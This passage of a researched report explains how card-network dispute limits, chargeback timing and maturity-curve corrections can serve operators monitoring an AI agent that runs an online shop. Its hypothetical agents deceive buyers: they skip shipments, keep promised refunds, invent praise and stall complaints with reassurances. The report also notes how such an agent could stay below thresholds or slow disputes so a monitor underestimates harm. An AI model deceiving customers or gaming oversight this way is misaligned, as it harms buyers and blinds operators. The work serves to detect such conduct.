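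Because of the minimum counts, the real limit depends on the merchant's size. The table gives the ratio a merchant must reach before each network's basic merchant limit applies, assuming steady monthly sales.

| Monthly sales on the network | Visa | Mastercard |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 30% | 2% |
| 20,000 | 7.5% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

A shop with 1,000 Visa sales a month would need a Visa ratio of 150% to reach the merchant limit. This is possible in theory, because a payment can count twice and some disputes concern earlier sales, but in practice the limit won't catch the shop, whatever its agent does.

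In the earlier table of deceptions, the invented agent that failed to ship a fifth of its lamps had about 73 disputes per 1,000 sales. If each dispute counted once, it would need about 20,500 Visa sales a month to reach 1,500 disputes, but only about 1,400 Mastercard sales a month to reach 100. The invented agent that promised $3.50 refunds to a fifth of its customers and kept the money had about 8 disputes per 1,000 sales. That 0.8% rate would keep it below both networks' limits however much it sold.

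Mastercard's limits will soon apply to smaller sellers. *Mastercard Global Merchant Audit Program (GMAP)* (2026), a notice from Checkout.com, announces a new programme that will monitor fraud and chargebacks together from 1 April 2027. Mastercard will also look separately at sub-merchants, the individual shops that take payments through a platform's shared account. A high dispute rate at one shop will then be harder to miss among the other shops' sales.

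ChargebackHelp's *Mastercard Global Merchant Audit Program Explained*, from a company that sells dispute services, says one planned category will require only five transactions, a ratio of 5%, and $5,000 in fraud reports and non-fraud chargebacks combined. A shop selling $40 lamps could qualify if 125 of its 2,500 sales were reported as fraud or charged back for other reasons. The formula excludes fraud chargebacks, so it doesn't count an unauthorised payment twice. Mastercard will charge nothing for the first six months in this category. It also plans to lower the existing 1.5% limit in steps to 0.9% by 2031.

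### Why an acquirer may act sooner

Visa sets stricter limits for acquirers than for merchants. It adds up the card-not-present payments of all an acquirer's merchants and calls the acquirer "above standard" at a ratio of 0.5% and "excessive" at 0.7%. In most regions, these labels apply only if the acquirer also has at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes, which can come from thousands of shops. PayPal's *Spring 2026 Release Guide* (2026) also lists an early-warning level for acquirers, which starts at 0.4% and carries no fee.

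One merchant with a high ratio of fraud reports and disputes to sales can push its acquirer over the 0.5% threshold. Suppose the acquirer's other merchants have 980,000 Visa sales and 4,300 fraud reports and disputes, a ratio of 0.44%. Adding the seller with 20,000 sales and 1,000 fraud reports and disputes raises the acquirer's ratio to 0.53% (5,300 out of 1,000,000), although this seller makes only 2% of the sales. Closing that seller's account would bring the acquirer back below the threshold.

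According to Checkout.com, Visa charges $4 for each fraud report or dispute when the acquirer is rated "above standard". The fee is $8 when the acquirer is rated "excessive" and the merchant's ratio is at least 0.5%, or when the merchant breaches the limit for merchants. Visa waives the fees for a first breach in twelve months. At the $4 rate, fees for the seller in the example would total $4,000 a month, even though the seller would not reach the merchant minimum.

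Stripe and Shopify both list a lower merchant tier, which starts at five fraud reports and disputes combined and a ratio of 0.5%. According to Stripe, Visa may charge fees at this level. A small shop can enter the tier with five disputes on 1,000 sales, so the lamp shop could cost its acquirer money long before it reached 100,000 sales.

Waiting is also risky because the acquirer must cover what the merchant cannot pay. A shop that has taken payment for thousands of lamps it cannot supply may have a moderate dispute rate today but no money left by the time the other buyers dispute their charges.

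Processors have similar reasons to act. TabaPay says its merchants' ratios affect it directly, so it monitors the ratios itself, contacts merchants who are approaching a limit, and helps them plan how to lower their ratios. It passes Visa's fees on to merchants at $8 to $10 each.

Some processors set their own limits. Shopify's is 1% over a rolling 90 days, across all card brands, according to *How Shopify calculates your chargeback rate in 2026* by Redo, a company that sells software to online shops. On that rate alone, a shop with 300 sales in that period would reach the limit with three chargebacks.

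A processor can also act on evidence other than disputes. Shopify calls the chargeback rate "one signal of many" and says it also looks for fake reviews, products that never ship and deceptive subscription settings. These checks could catch an agent that invents praise for its lamps, which would rarely lead to a dispute. They can also flag honest shops. Shopify says that 99.9% of its active merchants have never had a wrongful termination or rejection, which means about 1,000 in every million have.

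In October 2026, Visa introduced the Merchant Elevated Risk Program in Asia-Pacific to look at smaller and newer sellers. According to Stripe, Visa considers disputes, fraud reports, sales and declined payments together, and does not publish any thresholds. An agent in that region could not aim for a ratio just below the limit, because it would not know the limit.

### What follows a breach

The first consequences are mostly financial, and for a large seller they may be small. A merchant exactly at Visa's limit, with 1,500 fraud reports and disputes, would owe $8 for each, or $12,000 for the month. If it sold 100,000 lamps at $40 that month, the fee would be 0.3% of its $4 million revenue. An agent trying to maximise profit could treat the fee as a business expense.

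Mastercard's fines increase the longer a merchant stays above the limit. Stripe lists no fine for the first month above the lower limit, $1,000 a month for the second and third, and $100,000 a month from the nineteenth, or $200,000 in the higher tier. The merchant leaves the programme only after three consecutive months below the limit.

The merchant's acquirer or processor can impose heavier burdens. It may require a written plan that explains the disputes and how the merchant will reduce them, and it may hold back part of the merchant's takings as a reserve against future chargebacks. It may also close the account, which stops card sales through that provider.

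A closure can make it harder for the operator to get an account with another provider. Mastercard requires acquirers to search MATCH Pro, its database of terminated merchants, before accepting a new merchant. An acquirer that drops a merchant must add it to the database within five days if it has reason to believe that one of Mastercard's grounds for listing applies, and the entry stays for five years. Mastercard allows acquirers to accept a listed merchant, but Shopify says that a listing often leads to rejection and that it generally cannot accept such merchants itself.

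One ground is excessive chargebacks, which Mastercard's manual defines as chargebacks above 1.5% of sales over the previous three months, worth at least $5,000 in total. Shopify still gives an older rule of 1% in a single month, but The Green Sheet confirms that Mastercard now uses three months.

According to Shopify, this ground has no minimum number of chargebacks, so the price of the goods matters a lot. A shop that sells $1,000 sofas reaches $5,000 with five chargebacks, while the lamp shop needs 125. Visa's own database, the Visa Merchant Screening Service, has a much higher threshold for disputes. A merchant must have had 1,000 disputes in one month, worth at least 1.8% of its sales, and have failed to fix the problem.

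A MATCH Pro entry identifies the business and its owners by details such as name, address and tax number. It has no field for the AI agent that ran the shop. If a thousand operators use the same agent and it deceives customers in all their shops, each operator risks a separate listing, and nothing in the database will connect the cases to the agent. An operator who loses an account could also give the same agent to a business partner with a clean record.

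### What the limits are for

Visa and Mastercard clearly expect disputes to help them find dishonest sellers. Visa's fact sheet lists deterring "fraudulent and compromising business practices" as one purpose of the programme. Mastercard's (2025) advice to acquirers on scam websites includes chargeback monitoring, along with measures such as automated scans of merchants' sites.

The design of the limits, however, better fits the goal of keeping down the payment system's fraud and dispute costs. A dispute takes work to process whether a seller lied, a courier lost the parcel or a thief used the card. Visa counts all three and does not adjust the total when the merchant wins. Small merchants cost the system little even when a large share of their customers complain, so a high minimum count is reasonable for Visa, though it would be a strange choice for a programme meant mainly to find deceived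 buyers.

VAMP also has a limit for card testing, in which criminals try large numbers of card details on a merchant's checkout page. The merchant is usually a victim, but Visa still expects the merchant's acquirer to stop the attacks because they cause losses elsewhere.

An honest merchant can therefore breach the limit. Suppose thieves use stolen cards for 800 of a shop's 100,000 Visa sales, and the issuers both report and dispute every one. Each of those sales counts twice, so the total is 1,600 and the ratio is 1.6%, even though the shop has shipped every order and described every product accurately. Shopify acknowledges that excessive fraud and chargebacks, the most common grounds for listing a terminated merchant, can affect businesses that have broken no law or rule.

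A breach is still a good reason to investigate, starting with the reason codes, because the ratio alone doesn't distinguish disputes over missing lamps from disputes over stolen cards.

Staying below the limits is even weaker evidence of honesty, because a shop can do so if it is small, deceives people in ways they don't notice, or takes amounts too small to dispute. An operator checking only whether its agent is deceiving customers has no reason to copy the minimum counts. The lamp shop's tenth report of a missing order deserves attention, even though Visa would not apply its merchant limit until the total reached 1,500.

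Mastercard's separate Scam Merchant Monitoring Program targets deception more directly. ChargebackHelp's *Mastercard SMMP and What It Means for Merchants* describes the rules, which became enforceable on 24 July 2026. An acquirer must investigate a suspicious online merchant within 72 hours, even if the merchant is below every ratio limit. If the acquirer confirms a scam, it must immediately stop the merchant from accepting Mastercard.

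Several of the triggers depend on what buyers tell their banks. A merchant with no more than six months of Mastercard history triggers an investigation if two issuers report that it manipulated a cardholder, or if two issuers file chargebacks with documents that mention a scam. Two customers with different banks could therefore bring the lamp shop under investigation, although two disputes would barely change its ratio.

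A new merchant with at least 500 transactions also triggers an investigation if its combined refund and chargeback rate exceeds 5% over 30 days. ChargebackHelp explains that scam operators often refund some buyers to keep their chargebacks low, so counting both helps detect them. But an honest new shop that gives refunds generously can also come under suspicion. A new lamp shop with 600 Mastercard sales in 30 days would face an investigation after 31 refunds, even if every refund went promptly to a buyer who had changed their mind.

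## How late does the evidence arrive?

Disputes usually reach a merchant weeks after the sale, and a few take more than four months. Last month's sales will therefore show only some of the disputes they will eventually cause. A monitor can estimate the rest from how quickly disputes normally arrive, but the estimate will be wrong if buyers or banks have become faster or slower.

### Where the time goes

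A deceived buyer's claim passes through six stages before the bank tells the merchant about it. The table traces the claim for the lamp that never arrived, using invented dates.

| Stage | What determines its length | Days since payment when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The date the shop promised | 7 |
| Noticing | How soon the buyer misses the lamp | 10 |
| Trying the seller first | How long the shop's answers keep the buyer waiting | 24 |
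| Filing | When the buyer gets round to contacting the bank | 27 |
| Issuer's handling | Checks on the claim and any compulsory wait | 31 |
| Notice to the merchant | Messages through the network, acquirer and processor | 32 |

The longest stage here is the 14 days in which the buyer believes the shop's reassuring answers. Other deceptions take time to discover for other reasons. With a hidden monthly charge, for example, the buyer has no delivery to wait for but may not notice the charge until the second or third card statement.

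Whether a buyer has to contact the seller before disputing a charge depends on the rules. Visa tells issuers that cardholders must first try to settle a non-delivery dispute with the seller, unless local law prevents the issuer from requiring this. In the US, the CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, lets a buyer report undelivered goods to a credit card issuer without contacting the seller. Escalent found that three-quarters of disputes begin without the buyer contacting the seller, so one batch of missing lamps could lead to some disputes in the second week and others in the fifth.

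The issuer may also have to wait if the merchant named no delivery date. Quavo's *Services Not Provided or Merchandise Not Received 13.1*, a software company's copy of Visa's rule, gives the wait as 15 days from the sale. Stripe's *Chargeback time limits in the UK* says it is often 30 days. A merchant that names no date can therefore delay the evidence by several weeks.

After a US credit card holder reports a billing error, the issuer has 30 days to acknowledge it. The issuer must resolve it within two billing cycles and at most 90 days, according to the CFPB (2020). The merchant normally learns of the dispute sooner, when the issuer files the chargeback.

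A final ruling takes much longer. The payment company Adyen gives merchants up to 40 days to answer a Mastercard chargeback, and the decision can take another 70. For Visa, merchants have 18 days, or 9 for payments within the US or Canada, and the decision can take up to 60 more. Counting only disputes the merchant lost could therefore delay a monitor by more than three additional months, with little benefit, because cardholders win most cases.

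### Deadlines for buyers

US law gives credit card holders 60 days to report a billing error. The CFPB counts those days from when the issuer sends the first statement showing the error, so a cardholder charged just after one monthly statement may have almost 90 days from the charge to report it. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* gives the same 60 days for errors in electronic transfers, which include debit card payments.

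These legal rights don't cover every deceptive sale. For credit cards, undelivered goods count as a billing error, but complaints about quality do not, according to the card-issuing company Marqeta. A buyer whose lamp arrives but is much worse than described may have to rely on the card network's own rules.

Those rules usually allow 120 days. In Adyen's list this applies to Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover, while China's UnionPay allows 180 days and the instalment lender Affirm 60. When the period begins depends on the purchase, as Stripe's UK guide explains:

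| Purchase | Usual start of the 120 days |
|---|---|
| Digital goods, or goods bought in a shop | The transaction date |
| Physical goods ordered online | The expected delivery date |
| Travel, events and other future services | The date of the service |
| Goods with a fault or false description found later | Possibly the date the problem became apparent |

Because the start date can move, networks also set an outer limit, typically 540 days (nearly 18 months) from the payment. Visa's *Updates and Clarifications to Dispute Rule Language* applies both limits to buyers whose merchant went bankrupt before delivering. If the lamp shop takes a pre-order in January for delivery in October, a dispute filed the following January may still be in time.

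The time limit is less clear for buyers who discover a deception late. For Visa's narrow "misrepresentation" condition, Quavo's *Misrepresentation 13.5* counts the 120 days from the payment's processing date or from the day the buyer received the goods, and does not mention the day of discovery. It also lists a limit of 60 days from the buyer's first notice to the issuer if the buyer and merchant had been negotiating, up to a maximum of 540 days. Under this version, a buyer who never negotiated and learned of a false claim after six months would be too late.

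Once the deadline for disputes has passed, a monitor can treat a cohort, meaning all the sales from one period, as practically complete. But the deadline is a poor guide to how long a typical buyer takes to file a dispute.

### How long disputes take in practice

The most useful published measurements come from the payments company Ant International. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports when fraud chargebacks arrived for sales made in April and May 2026, and gives a combined figure that also includes fraud reports from banks.

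| Days after the sale | Fraud chargebacks received | Fraud reports and fraud chargebacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.1% | 65.5% |
| 60 | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| 90 | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| 120 | 99.4% | 98.3% |

More than a third of the fraud chargebacks took longer than a month, but 99% arrived within 119 days, almost exactly the usual deadline. The combined figure took 135 days to reach 99%, perhaps because an issuer can still report a fraud after the chargeback deadline.

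The percentages are slightly too high because the total includes only reports that had arrived by 26 October 2026, when the sales were 148 to 208 days old.

A bigger problem for the lamp shop is that Ant's figures cover only fraud, which in card data mostly means payments the cardholder called unauthorised. A cardholder can spot an unfamiliar charge the day it appears, but a buyer waiting for a lamp has no reason to complain until the delivery date has passed, and may then spend two weeks writing to the shop. Disputes over missing goods probably arrive later than the figures suggest, especially in the first month.

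Banks can find stolen cards faster still, because software flags odd spending and an investigator checks it. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured the time from the first fraudulent payment on a card to the bank's blocking of it. Banks blocked 1% of the cards within an hour, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. A payment to a dishonest lamp shop looks like any other purchase, so the bank has to wait for the buyer to dispute it.

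*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant payment system, Pix, uses statistics from the country's central bank to model how long victims take to report fraud. In the model, about 35% of victims report quickly, after a median of 20 minutes, and the rest take a median of five days. An average would describe neither group well. Card disputes may divide similarly between buyers who go straight to the bank and buyers who trust the seller for a while.

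Refund requests should be the earliest of the three main signals, because a buyer can write to the shop as soon as something seems wrong, and no bank has to check the claim first. There appears to be no published distribution of refund request delays comparable to Ant's for chargebacks.

Fraud reports seem to give little advance warning. Ant's day-30 figure for fraud reports and chargebacks combined is only 1.4 percentage points above its figure for chargebacks alone. The gap would be much larger if reports regularly came weeks before chargebacks. Stripe also warns that a fraud report can arrive after the dispute.

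### Estimating the disputes still to come

A monitor can correct for missing disputes with a maturity curve, written F(t). It gives the share of a cohort's eventual disputes that has arrived t days after the sale. On Ant's figures for fraud chargebacks, for example, F(30) is about 0.64. The correction is a single division:

expected disputes = disputes so far ÷ F(t)

Suppose the lamp shop makes 4,000 sales in March, and buyers dispute 12 of them within 30 days of the sale. If F(30) is 0.4, the monitor should expect 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30 disputes in total, or 0.75% of sales. The uncorrected rate, 12 ÷ 4,000 = 0.3%, would make the shop look unusually good.

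The value 0.4 comes from an invented curve for a shop whose disputes mostly concern delivery. The next table shows how the same cohort would develop if it eventually had 30 disputes.

| Days after the sale | F(t) | Disputes so far | Effect of one extra dispute on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.5 | +20 |
| 30 | 0.40 | 12 | +2.5 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 22.5 | +1.3 |
| 90 | 0.92 | 27.6 | +1.1 |
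| 120 | 0.99 | 29.7 | +1.0 |

At day 10 the correction is practically useless, because one dispute more or fewer changes the estimate by 20. By day 30 it is usable but still rough. With only 12 disputes, a 95% confidence interval for the expected total runs from about 16 to 52, or from 0.4% to 1.3% of sales. The interval allows for chance in the number of disputes but assumes the curve is exactly right. If F(30) could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, the central estimate alone ranges from 24 to 40.

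Waiting until day 90 still leaves a wide interval, about 20 to 44 with 28 disputes. By then, the uncertainty comes mainly from the small number of disputes.

A monthly report has to use each sale's own age when it estimates total disputes, because treating every sale as 30 days old makes the estimate too low. On 31 March, the sales from 1 March are 30 days old, but those from the last week have had almost no time to cause disputes. If sales are steady and F(t) rises in a straight line between the points in the table, only about 16% of the March cohort's disputes will have arrived, or roughly 5 out of 30. Dividing those 5 by F(30) gives an estimate of 12 or 13 disputes, less than half the true number.

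The same idea lets a monitor combine several cohorts:

dispute rate = all disputes so far ÷ the sum of F(age) over all sales

Suppose the shop has 4,000 sales aged 30 days, 3,000 aged 60 days and 2,000 aged 90 days. Weighting each group by F gives the equivalent of 1,600 + 2,250 + 1,840 = 5,690 fully matured sales. If buyers have disputed 43 of the 9,000 sales so far, the estimated dispute rate is 43 / 5,690, or 0.76%. Dividing by 9,000 instead would give 0.48%.

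The best source for F is the shop's own older sales, grouped by sale date and followed until the deadline has passed. A new shop has no such history and must use a curve from its processor or from similar shops. The curve should come from the same kind of dispute, since a curve for stolen cards would overstate the share of non-delivery disputes that had already arrived.

A monitor can sometimes avoid the curve by comparing two groups of sales of the same age. Han and colleagues did this when they tested fraud-screening models on payments to small and medium-sized merchants. They assigned payments at random to different models and compared the results when the payments were 11 to 83 days old. The new model's chargeback rate, measured by value, was 28% lower than the old one's, with a 95% interval of 11% to 42%. Many chargebacks had yet to arrive, but because the assignment was random, the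 groups were probably missing similar shares. An operator could compare two versions of its selling agent in this way, but the comparison would fail if one version were better at persuading buyers to wait before disputing a charge.

### How growth hides disputes

Many dispute rates divide the disputes that arrive in a month by that month's sales, although the disputes are over earlier sales. This matters little while sales are steady, but when a shop is growing, the rate is too low because it divides disputes from a smaller month by the sales of a larger one.

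Suppose a shop's sales rise by 30% a month, 2% of sales end in a dispute, and every dispute arrives two months after the sale. The shop makes 1,000 sales in January, 1,300 in February and 1,690 in March. The 20 disputes from January's sales arrive in March. Dividing those 20 disputes by March's 1,690 sales gives a dispute rate of 1.2%, although the true rate is 2%.

For monthly growth g and a delay of k months, the formula is:

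apparent rate = true rate ÷ (1 + g)^k

The difference can determine whether a large seller breaches a card network's limit. The shop's 1.2% is below a 1.5% limit, but Mastercard divides chargebacks by the previous month's sales. This removes one month of growth and gives 20 ÷ 1,300, or just over 1.5%.

A two-month delay for every dispute is an extreme case. If disputes arrived as quickly as Ant's fraud chargebacks, the apparent rate would be between 1.5% and 1.6%. The bias is worse for slow disputes, such as those over missing goods, and for agents that grow quickly. False claims can cause such growth by attracting more buyers.

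When growth stops, the apparent rate climbs to 2% within two months, even though the agent behaves no worse than before. An operator who switched to a new AI model in the meantime might wrongly blame the model. Falling sales inflate the apparent rate. If sales dropped by 30% a month, a true rate of 2% would appear as about 4%, so an honest shop's rate can look alarming when sales fall after Christmas.

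The remedy is to assign each dispute to the month of the original sale, which is possible because the processor's records link the dispute to the payment. A monitor with only monthly totals can use the formula for a rough correction if it has the growth rate and the usual delay.

### Research on late fraud data

Companies that screen payments for fraud dealt with late evidence long before AI agents ran shops. Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information*, studied the problem at Microsoft, whose online business treated a sale's fraud status as settled after 12 weeks. Using newer sales as they stood meant counting unreported fraud as legitimate, but relying only on older sales meant working with outdated information, because banks and Microsoft's own reviewers kept changing how strictly they approved purchases.

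The model combined the four most recent weeks of mature results with the incomplete chargeback rate from two weeks earlier. When that early rate was high, a smaller share of current purchases tended to be both approved by the bank and free of fraud (a rank correlation of −0.64).

The team tested the method for 10 weeks on Microsoft's sales and checked its forecasts 12 weeks later. The best version predicted the share of purchases that were approved and honest at each level of risk, typically with an error of about 8 percentage points. The published results compare five learning methods with one another but not with a forecast that ignores the incomplete data, so they don't show how much the early chargebacks improved the forecast.

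Early reports are not always worth acting on immediately. Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning*, used about 6.5 million records from a French banking group to predict which newly added bank accounts would receive fraudulent transfers. The bank identified most fraudulent accounts within days and labelled accounts genuine if it had found no fraud after 30 days. Models trained on complete monthly data outperformed models updated as soon as each fraud was identified. The two kinds of model also differed in other ways, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

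The 30-day rule may suit those transfers, but it would be a mistake for card sales. On Ant's figures, a monitor that labelled sales honest after 30 days without a dispute would misclassify about 36% of the sales that eventually led to a fraud chargeback.

Another approach is to use substitute indicators while the outcomes are missing. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this on 590,540 online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then tracked three indicators over five more 30-day periods: changes in the model's risk scores, in the payments' features (such as the amount), and in the model's uncertainty. All three can be measured without knowing which payments were fraudulent.

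Solozobov then altered the data to see what the indicators would detect. The indicators responded in all five periods when the payments' features changed, whether or not the fraud labels changed too. When only the labels changed, they detected nothing in any period, even though the recorded fraud rate had fallen to 0.2% by the end.

The last result follows from the design, since the indicators don't use the labels, but it is still the most relevant one for a selling agent. If the lamp shop's agent starts writing "in stock" when the shelves are empty, the prices, card types and times of purchase may stay the same. A monitor that tracks only those features would not detect the change until the disputes arrived.

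The five successes out of five are less impressive than they sound. Solozobov added strong artificial noise and counted a detection when the result differed enough from the result for the same data without the noise. A real monitor has no unaltered copy of its sales for comparison, and natural changes may be smaller than the added noise.

Solozobov also simulated periods of 30 to 180 days without new outcomes and scored the remaining evidence from 0 to 1. The score combines how complete, recent, reliable and representative the evidence is, and anything below 0.5 counts as insufficient. With no change in fraud, the score fell from 0.51 at day 30 to 0.42 at day 60 and 0.04 at day 180. When the relationship between payments and fraud changed, it was 0.24 at day 60. Solozobov chose the weights and the rate of decay, so these numbers illustrate the problem, but an operator can't use them to work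 out when its own evidence becomes too old.

### When the correction fails

The maturity curve relies on today's buyers and banks acting as quickly as those in the past. Solozobov calls this the main weakness of such curves but does not test them.

When disputes start to arrive more slowly, the agent looks better than it is. In the earlier example, 4,000 lamps will eventually cause 30 disputes. The monitor's calculation assumes that 40% arrive within 30 days, but only 20% now do, because the agent has begun to answer complaints with friendly promises. The monitor counts 6 disputes, divides by 0.4 and predicts a total of 15. The estimated dispute rate is therefore 0.375%, half the true rate, and the error can't be detected from the calculation alone.

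A faster process has the opposite effect. If banks make it easier to dispute a charge in their apps and 60% of disputes arrive within 30 days, the monitor counts 18 disputes by then and projects a total of 45, when the true total will be 30. It may then investigate an agent whose conduct hasn't changed.

Such changes can be large. *PixSim* assumes a median delay of 63 seconds before a fraud case opens under the 2026 Pix rules, compared with 20 minutes for the fast group and five days for the slow group under the earlier rules. Anyone who applied the old curve to the new reports would mistake what was mostly faster reporting for a sudden wave of fraud. In July 2025, Visa also cut the time merchants have to respond to a dispute from 18 days to 9 for payments within the US and Canada, according to Adyen. This could shorten the wait for rulings without changing when disputes open, which is another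 reason to count disputes from the day they open.

A monitor can check whether the speed of disputes has changed by measuring what share of the disputes from a cohort's first 60 days arrived in the first 30. On the invented curve, that share is 53% (0.40 ÷ 0.75). If a newer cohort's share is well below that, its disputes are probably arriving more slowly. However, the check takes 60 days, and with only 20 or 30 disputes, a moderate change could be due to chance.

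Measuring a sale's age from the promised delivery date removes one cause of error. If the shop changes its promised delivery time from one week to four, the time from sale to dispute will grow by about three weeks, but disputes may keep the same timing relative to the promised date. This matters most for pre-orders, which produce almost no disputes over missing goods in the first months, whether or not the agent intends to deliver.

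Early disputes can also be unrepresentative. Buyers can dispute an unfamiliar charge immediately but have to wait before reporting an undelivered order, so a cohort's first disputes may mostly concern stolen cards. If the agent stops shipping orders, the early total will barely change. Using a separate curve for each group of reason codes helps, though it leaves fewer disputes for each estimate.

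Even a perfectly accurate curve covers only the disputes that buyers eventually file. The estimate of 30 therefore leaves out any buyer who believes the agent's promises until the deadline for filing a dispute has passed.

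## How many disputes have nothing to do with a deceptive seller?

Most disputes probably have nothing to do with a deceptive seller, although the exact share can't be worked out from reason codes. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan (2016), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, studied US card payments from October 2013 to September 2014 in *Chargebacks: Another Payment Card Acceptance Cost for Merchants*. Nearly three-quarters of the Visa and Mastercard chargebacks were coded as fraud, processing errors or authorisation problems, none of which implies that the seller misled anyone. The rest include disputes over lost parcels and damaged goods as well as deception. A monitor needs to know how many disputes an honest shop of the same kind would have before it can draw conclusions from its agent's disputes.

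### Ordinary causes and how they look

Stolen cards are the largest cause of disputes that don't involve a deceptive seller. Fraud codes made up 53% of the chargebacks in the Kansas City data. A thief often sends the goods to an address the cardholder has never used, and may use several stolen cards to pay for parcels to the same address. The cardholder has usually never heard of the shop, so has no reason to write to it. A dispute over a hidden monthly charge can have the same code, but the goods went to the cardholder's own address, and the cardholder may have emailed the shop first. Checking the delivery address and the shop's inbox will separate many of these cases, except for digital goods, which have no delivery address.

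Couriers also lose and break things. In the Kansas City data, goods or services that never arrived caused about 7% of chargebacks, and complaints about quality another 7%. An honest shop's delivery disputes tend to cluster around one courier or one bad week, and its records show that each parcel was dispatched. If the agent never bought the lamps, there will be no genuine dispatch records, and changing the courier won't help. Damage and false descriptions both usually affect one product or batch, so the monitor has to read what buyers wrote to tell them apart. "Arrived cracked" suggests poor packing, while "this isn't brass" suggests a false listing.

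Subscriptions cause a large share of the disputes that don't involve stolen cards. For *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), the CFPB collected data from eight large US issuers. Cancelled recurring payments, which include utility bills and memberships, made up 40% of disputes on general-purpose credit cards in 2024, followed by services not received (21%) and cancelled purchases or missing credits (18%). The CFPB has no category for stolen cards, which probably explains why its ranking differs so much from the Kansas City ranking.

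Some of these subscribers don't remember signing up, according to Escalent, and others forget to cancel and then use a dispute to get their money back. Buyers typically dispute a forgotten subscription after months of undisputed payments, often at an annual renewal. If the subscription was hidden, disputes are more likely at the first or second charge, from buyers who never used the service. The most useful record is the shop's inbox. If the buyer asked to cancel in March and the agent charged the card again in April, the dispute is the shop's fault, even if the original sale was honest.

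An unfamiliar name on a card statement can lead even a satisfied customer to dispute a charge. The CFPB cites a survey in which up to 24% of people who had disputed a payment did so because they didn't recognise its description. The statement may show the processor's name instead of the shop's, or an abbreviation the buyer doesn't recognise. A dishonest seller could also choose a vague name so that buyers overlook a monthly charge. The operator can test whether the name is causing disputes by adding the shop's web address to it. Disputes caused by confusion should then fall, while buyers who never agreed to the charge will still object.

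Processing errors and authorisation problems each caused about 10% of the Kansas City chargebacks. Examples include duplicate charges, wrong currencies and payments the issuer had declined. According to Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan, issuers start these chargebacks without a complaint from the cardholder. Many often occur together after a software change. Deliberate overcharging can look similar, but accidental errors should sometimes favour the buyer, whereas the errors of an agent that pads its prices will all be overcharges. The monitor has to look for undercharges in the payment log, because customers won't dispute them.

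### How common is first-party misuse?

In first-party misuse, a buyer disputes the charge for a valid purchase they made. Some buyers lie to keep both the lamp and the $40, and others have forgotten the order. A false claim that the lamp never came has the same reason code as a true one. A delivery photograph or a history of similar claims may expose the false claim, but Escalent found that 20% of financial institutions don't track how many payments each cardholder disputes. Deliberate misuse is also more likely to come from a few repeat offenders, whereas an agent's false listing can mislead anyone who reads it.

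Most estimates of the rate of misuse come from companies that sell dispute services or from the card networks. Digital Transactions' *Nearly 44% of Chargebacks Are Labeled Friendly Fraud, Finds a Chargebacks911 Report* (2026) covers a survey by Chargebacks911, which the FTC sued in 2023. Chargebacks911's *The 2025 Cardholder Dispute Index Is Here* cites a much higher estimate from Visa. Mastercard's *What’s the true cost of a chargeback in 2025?* uses figures from the research firm Datos Insights, and Visa's *MRC Vegas 2026* reports on a global survey of online merchants.

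| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Transactions | 43.8% of chargebacks | Friendly fraud, based on answers from more than 250 merchants |
| Chargebacks911, citing Visa | Up to 75% of chargebacks | Misuse, apparently including confusion; an upper limit |
| Mastercard, citing Datos Insights | About 45% of chargeback volume | Stolen cards and deliberate misuse combined |
| Visa | 64% of merchants | Merchants who saw misuse increase, out of more than 1,200 |

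The 43.8% and 45% figures measure different things, so they don't confirm each other. Mastercard's 45% includes stolen cards, so the share for deliberate misuse alone must be lower. Visa's definition, as Digital Transactions gives it, also covers buyers who dispute a valid charge by mistake.

The 64% figure doesn't measure the share of disputes, and is hard to interpret even as a trend. Lokmat Times' *Real-time payments surge as global e-Commerce fraud rates ease* reports figures from the previous year, when 62% of merchants said misuse had increased but only 39% said they had experienced it. Those answers must come from different questions or different groups of merchants.

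Merchants' own estimates have another weakness as evidence of whether a merchant is honest. A shop that hides a subscription in its checkout page can call the resulting disputes friendly fraud, because the buyers did enter their card details. Companies that sell dispute services also benefit from high figures. Chargebacks911 says chargeback fraud and misuse cost merchants more than $170 billion a year in the US alone. That is five times Escalent's figure for the value of all card payments charged back in 2025, and handling costs can't easily explain so large a gap.

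Even a reliable percentage would be easy to apply wrongly. Suppose an honest lamp shop has 5 disputes per 1,000 sales, 2 of them from misuse, so misuse accounts for 40%. If the agent then starts deceiving buyers and causes 9 more disputes, the total rises to 14, but misuse still causes only 2. A monitor that dismissed 44% of the 14 as friendly fraud would remove about 6, or 4 too many. It should subtract an expected number of misuse disputes per 1,000 sales instead of a fixed share of disputes.

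### Typical dispute rates

The Kansas City study is old, but it uses processors' records instead of merchants' opinions. The processors handled more than 20% of US card purchases of the type then approved by signature, which included online orders but not debit payments with a PIN. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Sullivan divided the chargebacks received in the 12 months by the sales made in the same period. The table shows Visa and Mastercard chargebacks per 10,000 sales. "Remote" means online, telephone and mail orders.

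| Trade | All sales | In person | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department, big-box and clothing stores | 2.2 | 0.6 | 19 |
| Grocery, food and drug stores | 0.4 | 0.2 | 22 |
| Petrol stations | 1.1 | 1.1 | – |
| Restaurants, bars and caterers | 0.7 | 0.6 | 312 |
| Airlines, hotels and car hire | 13.0 | 11.3 | 271 |
| All merchants | 1.6 | 0.6 | 29 |

Whether a shop sells remotely or in person affects its chargeback rate more than almost anything else in the table. Remote sales led to chargebacks about 50 times as often as in-person sales. Of the 29 chargebacks per 10,000 remote sales, about 15 were for fraud, and the other 14 or so were for everything else, including every complaint about delivery, quality and cancellation. The ordinary dispute rate in the earlier lamp shop examples, 0.5% or 50 per 10,000, is rather high by comparison.

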